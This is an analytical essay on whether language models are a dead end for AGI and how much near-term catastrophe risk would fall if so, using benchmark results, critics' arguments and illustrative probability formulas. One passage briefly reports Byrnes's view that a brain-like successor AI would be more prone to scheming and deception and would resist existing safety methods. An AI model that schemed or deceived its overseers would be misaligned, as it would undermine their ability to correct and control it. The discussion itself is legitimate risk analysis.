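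One reason for caution is that a company can train a model on thousands of imitation games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, by accident or on purpose. The best score on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, also rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 in a competition whose winning programs can run offline (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

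The Remote Labor Index is much closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which puts GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. Freelance projects seldom have a single right answer that a program could check, so the gains are no longer limited to subjects like math and coding. But the best agent still falls short on most projects.

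Progress in mathematics has been faster still. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In the six months to early December, mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* by the LessWrong writer djbinder. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not just searching for counterexamples.

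These measurements rule out a stall up to late 2026, but one could still begin in 2027. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential trend eventually flattens, but argues that people keep expecting this to happen right away. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted curves to a well-known graph of AI capabilities and forecast that progress would level off. The next model released was well above the forecast.

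Alexander suggests that someone who knows nothing about what drives a trend should assume it will last about as long again as it already has. On one version of that rule, a seven-year-old trend has a $1 - 7/(7+2)$, or about 22%, chance of ending within two years. This is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance of a stall, but it has little bearing on the chance of a ceiling.

### Where the models still fail

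Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for those abilities among easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants, and put each one to 18 models six times. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

The stricter score is the chance that a model gets all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The best five models averaged only 85.8% on it, but a single mistake lowers the score sharply. A model that made one mistake in its 24 answers to a family, six per variant, would score one third for that family, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six answers to the variant with the mistake leave it out.

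About half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, which suggests that the models did not lack the underlying skill altogether. Some mistakes do fit Marcus's account of LLMs. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle in which the researchers had changed an important detail.

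The largest weakness is vision, which accounts for 73% of wrong answers. Models misjudge positions and directions or miscount objects that partly hide one another, and more reasoning helps little. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42 points on math and symbol tasks but by only 3 on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

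Language models' poor vision could be the kind of limit critics have in mind, and it has been improving quickly. On the vision questions, GPT-6 Astra had a strict score of 73.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra had 90.2%. Human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but each person answered a question only once, so their consistency is unknown. The researchers also kept only questions that earlier models sometimes got wrong, which makes the test better at finding weaknesses than at comparing models with people overall.

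Yann LeCun often says that AI can pass difficult exams, but no robot can clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher as any ten-year-old can. This gap is real, and success in mathematics does not close it, but a shortage of data may be part of the cause. The internet is full of text but has few first-person recordings of chores, and Transformer reports that startups now pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

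AGI, as defined earlier, concerns mental work, so an AI could qualify without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun would answer that all planning depends on understanding cause and effect in the world. If so, LLMs should also do badly at long and varied office work, but that claim is harder to maintain now that scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen.

### What would count against a ceiling?

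Carlini, a computer scientist who once thought LLMs were toys, asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to say in advance what it is and what result would change their minds. Known physical laws prevent a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon, but nobody knows of a comparable law for LLMs. He had proposed limits himself, including that text prediction would never produce a world model or more than a few coherent paragraphs, and LLMs then passed them. In 2025 he still suspected that some limit exists, though he had "no earthly idea" what it would be.

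Byrnes's linear algebra experiment is probably the best test that a critic has proposed. It controls what is in the training data, so the model could not succeed by remembering linear algebra. If the model could extend the subject from a textbook alone, his main claim about fixed weights would be wrong. But the experiment requires training a large model from scratch on carefully filtered data, and nobody had run it when he described it. An easier version would give a model several months of work in an unfamiliar organization and check whether it improves as a new employee does.

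Without such a test, a critic can usually explain a success as a new combination of old ideas. Another commenter asked Byrnes about programming tasks that take a person eight hours, which seem to involve some learning. He replied that someone who had read two billion lines of code, roughly a century of reading day and night, could do them without learning anything new. In March 2026 he wrote that LLMs had impressive results in mathematics but had not produced useful new concepts. The proofs that followed show that combining existing concepts can go much further than many people expected, but they don't directly refute his claim, since one can prove a theorem without new concepts.

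In 2014, Marcus proposed his own test, in which an AI must watch a new film, follow what is happening and explain why a character acted a certain way or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that he would be "genuinely impressed" by an AI that could do this with films outside its training data. This is a clear test of understanding, but it doesn't require the model to learn anything lasting, so passing it would not weaken Byrnes's argument.

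In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that it builds symbolic world models, which he has recommended for nearly a decade. He disputes the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that the model is AGI. He thinks the key question is how robust the new ability is, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

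Astra's 21% on the Remote Labor Index fits that prediction, though Claude Fable 5.2 had scored nearly twice that by November. Marcus also deserves some credit for recommending symbolic world models. But in December 2025 he called the lack of world models a central failing of LLMs, and nine months later Astra, which is descended from LLMs, was building some. Either LLMs can acquire at least part of what he said they lacked, or OpenAI has added something that makes Astra more than an LLM. Marcus himself points out that outsiders don't know enough about how Astra works to say which.

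ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI either. The games in its test are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, while much of human life has none of these features. Before anyone did well on the test, the foundation said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now working on tests of open-ended invention, which could still reveal a limit.

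## If language models are a dead end, how much does near-term risk fall?

If the critics are right and LLMs never become AGI, the risk of a near-term catastrophe falls, because there is one fewer way to reach AGI. How far it falls depends on how much of the risk came from LLMs rather than from other systems people might build.

### The calculation

Let *L* be the chance that LLMs reach AGI within some period. Let *S* be the chance that a successor paradigm does so within the same period if LLMs do not. The chance that AGI arrives at all is then

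$$L + (1-L)S$$

because the successor makes a difference only in the cases where LLMs fall short. If LLMs are a dead end, *L* becomes zero and the chance of AGI falls to *S*. Assume that AGI is equally dangerous however people build it, and that catastrophe requires AGI. The danger per AGI then cancels out, and the fraction of the original risk that remains is

$$\frac{S}{L+(1-L)S}$$

The figures below are illustrations, not estimates. They assume a ten-year period in which LLMs had an even chance of reaching AGI (*L* = 0.5).

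| *S* (illustrative) | Chance of AGI with LLMs in the running | Chance of AGI if LLMs are a dead end | Share of the risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 51% | 2% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 60% | 75% |

All three rows assume that language models are a dead end, yet the risk falls by nearly 100% in one and by only a quarter in another. Critics who say that a plateau "sharply lowers" the risk are therefore making a claim about *S*, whether or not they mention it. With *L* at 0.5, *S* must be below about 5% for the risk to fall by nine-tenths, and below a third for it to fall by half. The middle row is not an extreme guess, since Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, estimates a 25% chance of another advance as big as the LLM within three years.

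The size of the fall also depends on what a person believed beforehand. Someone who gave LLMs only a 10% chance and a successor 25% would still have 77% of the original risk after ruling LLMs out. A critic who has thought for years that LLMs were hopeless gets no new reassurance from the dead-end claim, because their estimate already includes it. For that critic, the risk is *S* multiplied by the danger of AGI, so it is low only if *S* or the danger is low.

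Being fairly sure that LLMs are a dead end is also much less reassuring than being certain, at least for people who think a successor is unlikely. Suppose the evidence reduces *L* from 0.5 to 0.05 instead of to zero. With *S* at 0.02, 14% of the original risk remains, rather than 4%, because most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the critics are wrong about LLMs. With *S* at 0.25, 46% remains, rather than 40%. The test results of 2026 are consistent with a ceiling, but they hardly justify certainty that there is one.

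### What counts as an LLM

The split between *L* and *S* depends on what counts as an LLM. A reader of Steven Byrnes's 2023 post *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* pointed out that people who call LLMs a dead end may mean that the current design will fail at any size, that any transformer trained to predict language will fail, or that a language model could succeed only with a different architecture or training process. These claims differ in how far they rule out an AI that is nearly an LLM.

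Even if LLMs can't reach AGI on their own, they could still make up a large part of it. One commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post *Foom & Doom 1* agreed that LLMs lack something important but expected AGI to look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM".

Calling such a hybrid a successor instead of an LLM doesn't change how likely it is, but it can greatly change the formula's answer. In the middle row of the table, suppose that half of the 50% assigned to LLMs is for hybrids. If hybrids count as successors, *L* falls to 0.25 and *S* rises to 0.5, while the total chance of AGI stays at 62.5%. Ruling out LLMs then leaves 80% of the risk instead of 40%.

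Defining "LLM" narrowly makes the dead-end claim easier to defend but less reassuring. The claim removes most of the risk only if it covers both the models and whatever companies are likely to attach to them.

### A shorter period

The critics' argument is stronger over a few years than over ten. Here are similar illustrations for a three-year period, with the chance that LLMs reach AGI reduced to 20%.

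| *S* over three years (illustrative) | Share of the risk that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2% |
| 0.03 | 13% |
| 0.15 | 47% |

These figures assume that shortening the period reduces *S* by more than it reduces *L*. That is reasonable because LLMs already exist and companies are scaling them. Researchers may still need to discover a successor, show that it works and build it up to full strength, which could take most of three years.

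Without that lead time, considering a shorter period would help the critics' argument much less. Suppose LLMs and their successor each had a constant yearly chance of reaching AGI that matched the ten-year figures of 50% and 25%. Over three years, the chances would be about 19% and 8%, and ruling out LLMs would still leave 32% of the risk, compared with 40% over ten years. Both risks are lower over three years, but LLMs account for about the same share of them. The critics need a reason to think that a successor would take longer than LLMs to reach AGI, as well as being less likely to reach it.

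If language models are a dead end and no other approach is close to AGI, most of the catastrophe risk over the next two or three years probably disappears. Byrnes agrees, writing in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that people who expect LLMs to plateau can probably feel confident that AI won't transform the world imminently.

This is a substantial concession because some warnings, such as Coxon's of extinction by the end of the decade, cover only the next few years. Anyone who shares that fear because of LLM progress should be much less afraid if they come to accept that LLMs are a dead end. They should also doubt plans that make sense only if AGI arrives in 2028.

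A critic could also argue that *S* itself should fall. ChatGPT persuaded many people that AGI was near. If the methods behind it turn out to lead nowhere, those people will have lost one of their main reasons for expecting AGI soon by any route. This is a fair objection to an estimate of *S* based only on general excitement about AI. It has less force against an estimate based on the number of researchers looking for alternatives, or on the hardware they could use, since a limit in LLMs would not make either disappear.

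### Accepting the dead end and still expecting catastrophe

Byrnes's 2023 post is the fullest statement of the view that language models are a dead end but AI will probably still end in disaster. He asks whether a plateau in language models would prove that worry about AI is wrong, and answers, "No no no, a million times no". *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025) gives his probability of doom as 90%. People usually give such figures without a deadline, so his is compatible with a fairly safe decade.

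He writes about "transformative AI", meaning AI that would radically change the world, which is close enough to AGI here. He thinks it is obvious that someone will build it eventually, because computer chips will one day be able to run algorithms like the brain's, as insightful as any human but a hundred times faster. What he considers uncertain is the kind of algorithm, and he arranges the possibilities by their distance from LLMs:

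- **A and B** are LLMs. A is the purest case, in which scaling is more or less all that developers need.
- **C** is a broad category of systems beyond LLMs, including many that Byrnes says have never occurred to him.
- **D** is further from LLMs.
- **E** is further still and covers systems that don't use deep neural networks.

People who expect LLMs to plateau think A and B will fall short, and they usually think C will too. Byrnes gives all three a fairly low chance, though he is less confident about C because it covers so much. He considers E the most likely, and says he may be the only full-time researcher on catastrophic AI risk who does. His model for E is the human brain, which contains networks of neurons but not deep neural networks in the engineering sense.

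The dead-end claim removes categories A and B, and perhaps C, but it doesn't establish how dangerous D and E would be or when they might arrive. Byrnes mainly argues that people keep treating a reason to doubt one kind of AI as a reason not to worry about any kind.

One of Byrnes's examples is Venkatesh Rao's essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. Rao spends about 7,000 words arguing that a language model trained on internet data won't be a powerful agent, but an AI trained with a robot body could be. Byrnes doubts that a body is necessary, but grants it for the sake of argument. He replies that people will obviously build AIs with bodies sooner or later, so the discussion should turn to whether those would be dangerous. Rao instead treats the need for a body as if it settles the matter.

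Byrnes's other example is Sarah Constantin's *Why I am not an AI doomer*. Constantin accepts that AGI is possible, that by default it would kill everyone, and that making an AI value human life is difficult and may be impossible. She disputes only that this will happen soon and through scaling LLMs. Byrnes thinks she should have chosen another title. That is a little harsh, since many people use "doomer" for someone who expects human extinction within a few years. But he is right that her position offers no comfort about AGI itself. On her premises, the chance of catastrophe in any period is close to the chance of AGI in that period, so her position is reassuring only because she expects AGI to come later.

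*A Bear Case* takes a similar position to Byrnes's. It also rejects every known route from LLMs to AGI, acknowledges not knowing the timing, and predicts that by default everyone will die within a year of the breakthrough.

### A worry older than LLMs

Byrnes also points out that the case for worrying about AI long predates LLMs, and he says most writing about extinction from AI doesn't depend on them. The dates of the best-known books support him. A reviewer in Lawfare lists Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) among the earlier works on catastrophic AI. Bostrom's book came out three years before the transformer, and even Russell's, the latest of the three, came out three years before ChatGPT.

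A flaw in LLMs therefore can't refute the general argument, because LLMs were never one of its premises. But a critic can reply that this older argument was mostly about what would happen if AGI arrived, and much less about when it would arrive. Many people based their estimates of when on the success of LLMs. The fact that the worry predates LLMs is thus good evidence that a successor could be dangerous, but weak evidence that one will arrive within ten years.

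Safety researchers are partly to blame for the confusion. In 2023 Byrnes noticed that some of them spoke and acted as though transformative AI would certainly be an LLM, yet when he asked directly, they gave a chance of 50% or more that it would lie outside categories A to C. The charitable explanation, he wrote, is that LLM-based AI would be the more urgent danger and the easier one to work on. By 2025 he thought that more than 95% of people working on AI safety, alignment and governance saw LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence. A critic who listens to them could reasonably conclude that the whole case for AI risk depends on LLMs. Byrnes advises people who expect AI to kill everyone, but are unsure that it will be an LLM, to try harder to say so.

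### Would the successor be as dangerous?

The formula assumes that it would be, but Byrnes expects it to be worse. He wrote in 2023 that he would be slightly *less* worried if he believed that pure LLMs were enough for transformative AI. He gives his reasons in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he estimates that the successor is probably 5 to 25 years away.

He expects the successor to be "brain-like AGI", built on a learning algorithm similar to the one in the human cortex. Unlike LLMs, such a system would not get a quick start by imitating human text. It would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did with chess. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes very little more.

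If the successor develops in the same way, it will look unimpressive for most of its history. Byrnes guesses that it could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligent within two years, and possibly within a single training run. Companies might not release it, or even use it much themselves, before then. People would then have little chance to learn from the mistakes of weaker versions, as LeCun expects them to when he says that gradual progress will keep AI safe.

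Byrnes also expects the successor to be more prone to scheming and deception than LLMs are. In a companion post, *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that aligning it would be far harder than most researchers focused on LLMs believe, though not quite as hard as Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks. Some safety methods that companies developed for LLMs might not work on it at all.

The claim about speed is the weakest part of this argument. We know from the human brain that a learning algorithm can reach general intelligence, but not how long engineers would take to get from a weak version to a superhuman one. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself under fixed rules and get each result immediately, whereas an AI learning to run a company or develop a drug would often have to wait for real-world results. Byrnes presents his numbers as guesses. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them,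 because he has deliberately not published his full case against LLMs, fearing that a correct account of what they lack would help someone build the AI he is worried about.

His reply to the critics depends on much less, only that someone will eventually build a successor and that nobody yet knows how to make it safe. A person could accept both and still reject everything he says about brains and sudden takeoff.

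The more dangerous the successor is, the more of the original risk remains. With *L* at 0.5 and *S* at 0.25, 67% of the risk would remain if the successor were twice as dangerous as an LLM that had become AGI, and 22% if it were half as dangerous.

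## How soon could a successor be discovered?

The tables in the last section used made-up values of *S*, the chance that a successor reaches AGI if LLMs don't. A real estimate has to start with how long it would take to discover a successor, which few people have estimated. Scott Alexander did in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), using a method simple enough to check in full.

He first asks how new the new paradigm would have to be. These are his landmarks on the road to modern LLMs:

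- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multilayer perceptron, a neural network with several layers
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer, and with it the LLM
- 2022: chatbots trained on human feedback
- 2024: chain of thought, with more computation at the time of use

Alexander treats the list as an evolutionary tree. Today's chatbots all share a recent common ancestor, while an LLM and a very different neural network share only a distant one. The further back AGI branches off, the more there is left to invent. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. He says the best-known skeptics would not put the branch point much further back. LeCun thinks the first AGI may be a deep learning system that isn't an LLM, and Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. The missing advance would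 then be about as big as the transformer, or perhaps as big as deep learning.

### From the last advance to the next

Alexander uses Lindy's law, which is to expect something to continue for about as long as it already has. He applies the same rule to the current trend in AI. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects to wait about nine more years for an advance of that size. He expects to wait sixteen years for one as big as deep learning.

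*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the idea with geysers. If a sign lists a geyser's last eruption as 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of a very long cycle. If the sign lists the last eruption as ten minutes ago, you can reasonably expect another within the hour.

To turn this into a formula, assume that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. Let *f* be the fraction of the gap that has already passed, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If *a* years have passed since the last advance, the whole gap is *a*/*f* years long. The remaining wait is longer than *t* years whenever *f* is less than *a*/(*a* + *t*), so

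$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The advance has a 50% chance of coming by *t* = *a*, so the median wait is nine years for an advance like the transformer and sixteen for one like deep learning. It has a 25% chance of coming by *t* = *a*/3, which is three years for an advance like the transformer and a little over five for one like deep learning. Alexander observes that people who expect AGI from LLMs alone think it will take about the same time, three to five years.

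Over ten years, the formula gives a 53% chance of another advance like the transformer and a 38% chance of another like deep learning. These are chances of a discovery, which someone would still have to build up to full scale. The formula also gives a 10% chance that the next advance like the transformer takes more than 81 years. A critic could therefore accept all of Alexander's arithmetic and still think there is a 47% chance that no advance like the transformer arrives by 2036.

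### Which advances count?

The results depend heavily on which landmark the missing advance has to match. Here is the same formula applied to most of the list.

| An advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Chatbots (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
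| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| The multilayer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

By this formula, someone who thinks LLMs need only one more trick like chain of thought should expect a successor very soon, while someone who thinks the field took a wrong turn in the 1960s should put the chance of finding one within ten years at 14%. Alexander's choice of the middle rows is reasonable given what LeCun and Marcus say, but the formula gives no basis for choosing between the rows.

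The list is also one person's selection, made in hindsight. Applied in 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, the rule would have given a 53% chance of another landmark by 1986. The next one on Alexander's list is deep learning, which came 34 years after 1976. But he leaves out backpropagation, the method used to train almost all neural networks, which became widely known in 1986. If it were on the list, the next landmark would fall just within the forecast period. The rule is also so vague that it is hard to refute. Even without backpropagation, the formula gives a 21% chance of a wait of 34 years or more, so the long gap is only weak evidence against it.

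A more serious problem is that an advance can be as big as the transformer without being the one that AGI needs. For example, cutting the cost of training a hundredfold would be widely seen as a revolution, but the models might still be unable to learn from experience in a lasting way. Alexander estimates the wait for the next big advance of any kind. The wait for a particular one must be at least as long, and could be much longer. So unless the pace of discovery has risen, 53% looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate of the chance of finding the right idea within ten years.

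### Is a discovery like a geyser?

Alexander thinks the pace of discovery has risen. He argues that new paradigms get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas, but fields also gain researchers, so the time between advances usually stays about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown at what he calls an unprecedented pace for a science, and AI is starting to do research as well. He therefore treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait for the next paradigm.

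The field's growth is a good reason to expect faster progress, but it matters what the new researchers work on. Alexander himself writes that leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs still improve with scale. If so, much of the growth since 2017 has gone into LLMs and done little to bring their successor closer, which weakens the case for treating nine years as an upper bound.

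Alexander expects this to change quickly once scaling fails. He predicts "a few months of confusion" while companies try the proposals they already have, before progress resumes. The only reason he gives for expecting months instead of years is that companies have many such proposals. One of them may well be right, since few people in 2017 could have known how much the transformer would matter, but having many untested ideas is poor evidence that one of them will work.

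His own *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a case in which no successor came. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The last generation topped out at about 3,500 kilometers per hour, and the record still stands because nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to build anything faster. That explanation hardly applies to AI, since many people are willing to pay for the next generation. Still, the example shows that a field can run out of paradigms, and that nobody could have predicted this from the length of the earlier gaps.

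Alexander defends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance". Otherwise, he writes, it is better to understand the process behind a trend, as an engineer could have done to work out the top speed of the last engines. Discovery in AI falls between these cases because nobody can say which idea is missing, but people know a good deal about how many researchers and chips are available. Lindy's law uses none of that information. It also assumes a Pareto distribution, and Alexander says he doesn't know what that means in the case of AI.

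Using a different curve changes the odds of a long wait far more than those of a short one. If advances like the transformer came at random, averaging one every nine years no matter how long it had been since the last, the chance of one within three years would be 28%, close to Lindy's 25%, and within ten years it would be 67% instead of 53%. The chance of still waiting after thirty years would be only 4%, compared with 23% under Lindy's law. The claim that a single advance could plausibly come soon therefore doesn't depend on Lindy's law in particular, though it does depend on only one advance being needed.

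### How many advances are needed?

Newport, who thinks superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations" away, would say that there are several. If he is right, the wait is much longer, even if each innovation is as likely to come soon as Alexander thinks. The steady-rate model can show by how much. When *k* advances must come one after another, at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance that all of them arrive within *t* years is

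$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^j}{j!}$$

With one advance every nine years, *λ* is 1/9.

| Advances needed in sequence | Median wait | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 67% |
| 2 | 15 years | 31% |
| 3 | 24 years | 10% |
| 5 | 42 years | 0.6% |

This is the best argument for step 3, the claim that no successor will arrive in the near term. The chance of a successor within ten years is two in three if one advance is missing, one in ten if three are missing, and almost zero if five are. A critic who could show that AGI needs three separate breakthroughs, each as hard as the transformer and each depending on the one before, would have good grounds for expecting no successor within ten years.

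Newport doesn't show this. He doesn't list the innovations, so readers can't tell whether "many, many" means three or thirty, or how big each one is, which matters just as much. Alexander lists three since 2017, or about one every three years, if chatbots and chain of thought count as key innovations. At that rate, the median wait for three more would be eight years, with a 65% chance of getting them within ten. Even five more would have a 24% chance of arriving within ten years. Newport is also writing about superintelligence, and AGI may need fewer innovations.

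The missing pieces could also be found in parallel. Suppose three are needed, none depends on the others, and separate groups look for all three at once, each with an average wait of nine years. Compared with finding them one after another, the median wait for all three falls from 24 years to 14, and the chance of finishing within ten years rises from 10% to 30%. This assumes the field can make progress on each of three problems as fast as it used to on one. That takes more researchers, but the field now has many more than in 2017. Some problems can't be worked on in parallel because one depends on the solution to another. For example, nobody could have trained a reasoning model before there was an LLM to train.

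Some of the missing innovations may also exist already. A commenter on Newport's post took the rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 during 2026 as a sign that the remaining innovations were "ripe to be solved". That is a lot to infer from one benchmark, but a critic who listed world models among the missing innovations in 2025 should at least consider whether they are still missing.

### Would the failure of LLMs push the date back?

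None of these calculations depends on whether LLMs succeed. Alexander's formula gives 53% whether LLMs are about to reach AGI or never will, because its only input is the age of the transformer. Many critics will find this absurd, and it is the starting point for the strongest objection to an early successor.

Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical theories of ideal agents, argued in a comment on Byrnes's 2025 post *Foom & Doom 1* that the success of LLMs is the only reason people expect AGI very soon. If LLMs won't get there, he saw "no compelling reason" to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. He pointed out that neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's core algorithm for intelligence, if there is one. He also argued that some intelligent behavior from LLMs before they plateaued wouldn't mean AGI was one simple insight away, and he called this "a big sigh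 of relief".

Wyeth is right that the failure of LLMs would be evidence that AGI is hard. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one. If it is easy, LLMs have a 70% chance of solving it, and some other approach has a 50% chance within ten years. If it is hard, those chances are 10% and 5%. Before anyone knows how LLMs turn out, the other approach has a 27.5% chance. If LLMs then fail, the problem is probably hard, and the chance drops to about 16%. That is a large drop, but it still leaves a substantial risk. The figure would be near zero only if other approaches had little chance even on an easy problem.

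Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied with a reason to expect AGI that doesn't depend on LLMs. Computing has only just become cheap enough for researchers to run experiments that use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. He estimated that amount at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 30 years. In 2025 a training run of that size cost about $200,000, and he expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. A group with a million dollars could then afford about 33 runs instead of five.

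People can now afford many experiments of that size, and some much bigger ones. If AGI tends to arrive around the time this becomes possible, it would arrive around now. The "biological anchors" forecasting method treats a lifetime's computation as one guess at what training AGI would take. Greenblatt pointed out that most of the probability attached to this guess falls within the next ten years.

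Wyeth found this plausible but not compelling. He asked why the benchmark should be a single lifetime rather than something closer to all of evolution, which produced the brain that does the learning. Greenblatt gave evolution less weight because it seems "insanely inefficient" as a search. Wyeth replied that evolution also involved far more data than one lifetime provides.

They disagreed about how much of human intelligence is learned and how much is inherited. Byrnes's post has an argument that favors learning. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the whole body as well as the brain, so the brain's learning algorithm can't be very complicated. Anyone trying to find an equally good one therefore probably wouldn't have to rerun evolution. But even a simple algorithm can take a long time to find, just as opening a safe with a ten-digit combination can take up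 to ten billion attempts.

The price of computing also can't be the only obstacle. OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2022, around 70 times Greenblatt's figure for a human lifetime, and the result was not AGI. If human-scale computation is enough with the right algorithm, then researchers still lack that algorithm. Cheap computing lets many more people look for it, which should shorten the search, but nobody knows how many attempts it will take.

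Greenblatt didn't think these reasons alone should raise anyone's probability of AGI within ten years above about 25%. His own estimate was about 20% if LLM progress fizzled, depending on how it fizzled. Wyeth replied that he wasn't sure they disagreed. He had mainly wanted people to stop assuming that AGI would come within a decade regardless.

Their exchange gives a better estimate of *S* than Alexander's formula does, because it takes the failure of LLMs into account and is about AGI itself rather than any big advance. If *S* is 20% and LLMs had an even chance of reaching AGI, a third of the original risk would remain if LLMs turned out to be a dead end. The risk would have fallen sharply, as the critics say, but it would not be negligible.

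### Would someone have found it already?

A critic could argue from economics that *S* should be lower. A much better paradigm than the LLM would be worth a fortune, and thousands of clever people have been looking for ways to improve AI, so if such a paradigm existed, someone would have found it. In his post, Byrnes answers this argument, which he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

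He concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely make a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier. But he lists exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat, which has more of its wood where players hit the ball and caught on only in 2025. He also mentions causal inference, which confused people for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

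Byrnes also argues that a huge reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize and the promise of lasting fame. But the problem dates from 1859, so the example is at least as useful to someone who expects a long wait.

Byrnes's main answer is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and scientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. This one design enabled people to develop farming, science and rockets. The cortex shows that at least one powerful learning algorithm exists that nobody has worked out, so a better paradigm can exist even though nobody has found one. That doesn't mean anyone will find it soon, and Byrnes acknowledges that people have spent decades and billions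 of dollars on the problem without success.

The search for something better than the transformer has gone similarly. Another commenter on his post named several newer designs, including Mamba and RWKV, that match the transformer but don't clearly beat it, and concluded that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the overall approach could be the bottleneck, in which case a design from outside it might do much better. Years of well-funded work have produced alternatives to the transformer but no large improvement over it. This is moderate evidence that a successor isn't close, at least among designs that resemble the transformer.

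Byrnes's own guess of 5 to 25 years allows for both possibilities. He doubts that anyone will find a successor in under five years, given the state of the research. But the field went from no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, which also took five years, and deep learning as a whole was a backwater as recently as 2012. He doesn't say which part of his range is most likely. If a successor were certain to arrive within that range, and equally likely to arrive in any year of it, the chance of one within ten years of his writing would be 25%, the most that Greenblatt thought his own argument could support.

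## Would hardware built for language models speed up a successor?

Whoever has the idea for a successor must still prove it at small scale, by training a modest model that does something better than existing methods, and then scale it up until it is powerful enough to matter. The last section's estimates, such as a 53% chance of another advance like the transformer within ten years, were for the idea alone. If scaling up took another five years, the idea would have to arrive by 2031 for a scaled-up successor to exist within the same ten years, and the same formula would give a 36% chance. With a two-year delay it would give 47%. The delay matters much more over a shorter period. The chance of a fully scaled successor by 2031 is zero with a five-year delay and 25% with a two-year one.

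In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander expects a short delay between the invention of a new paradigm and its use at scale. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he argues that developers needed most of that time to build bigger models, "and we've already scaled up". If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, he writes, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

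### From the transformer to ChatGPT

The Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 showed that it worked using a single machine with eight chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that training every model in their paper, including the variants built to test which parts mattered, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The transformer translated between languages better than earlier systems, which was enough to interest other researchers, but it couldn't hold a conversation.

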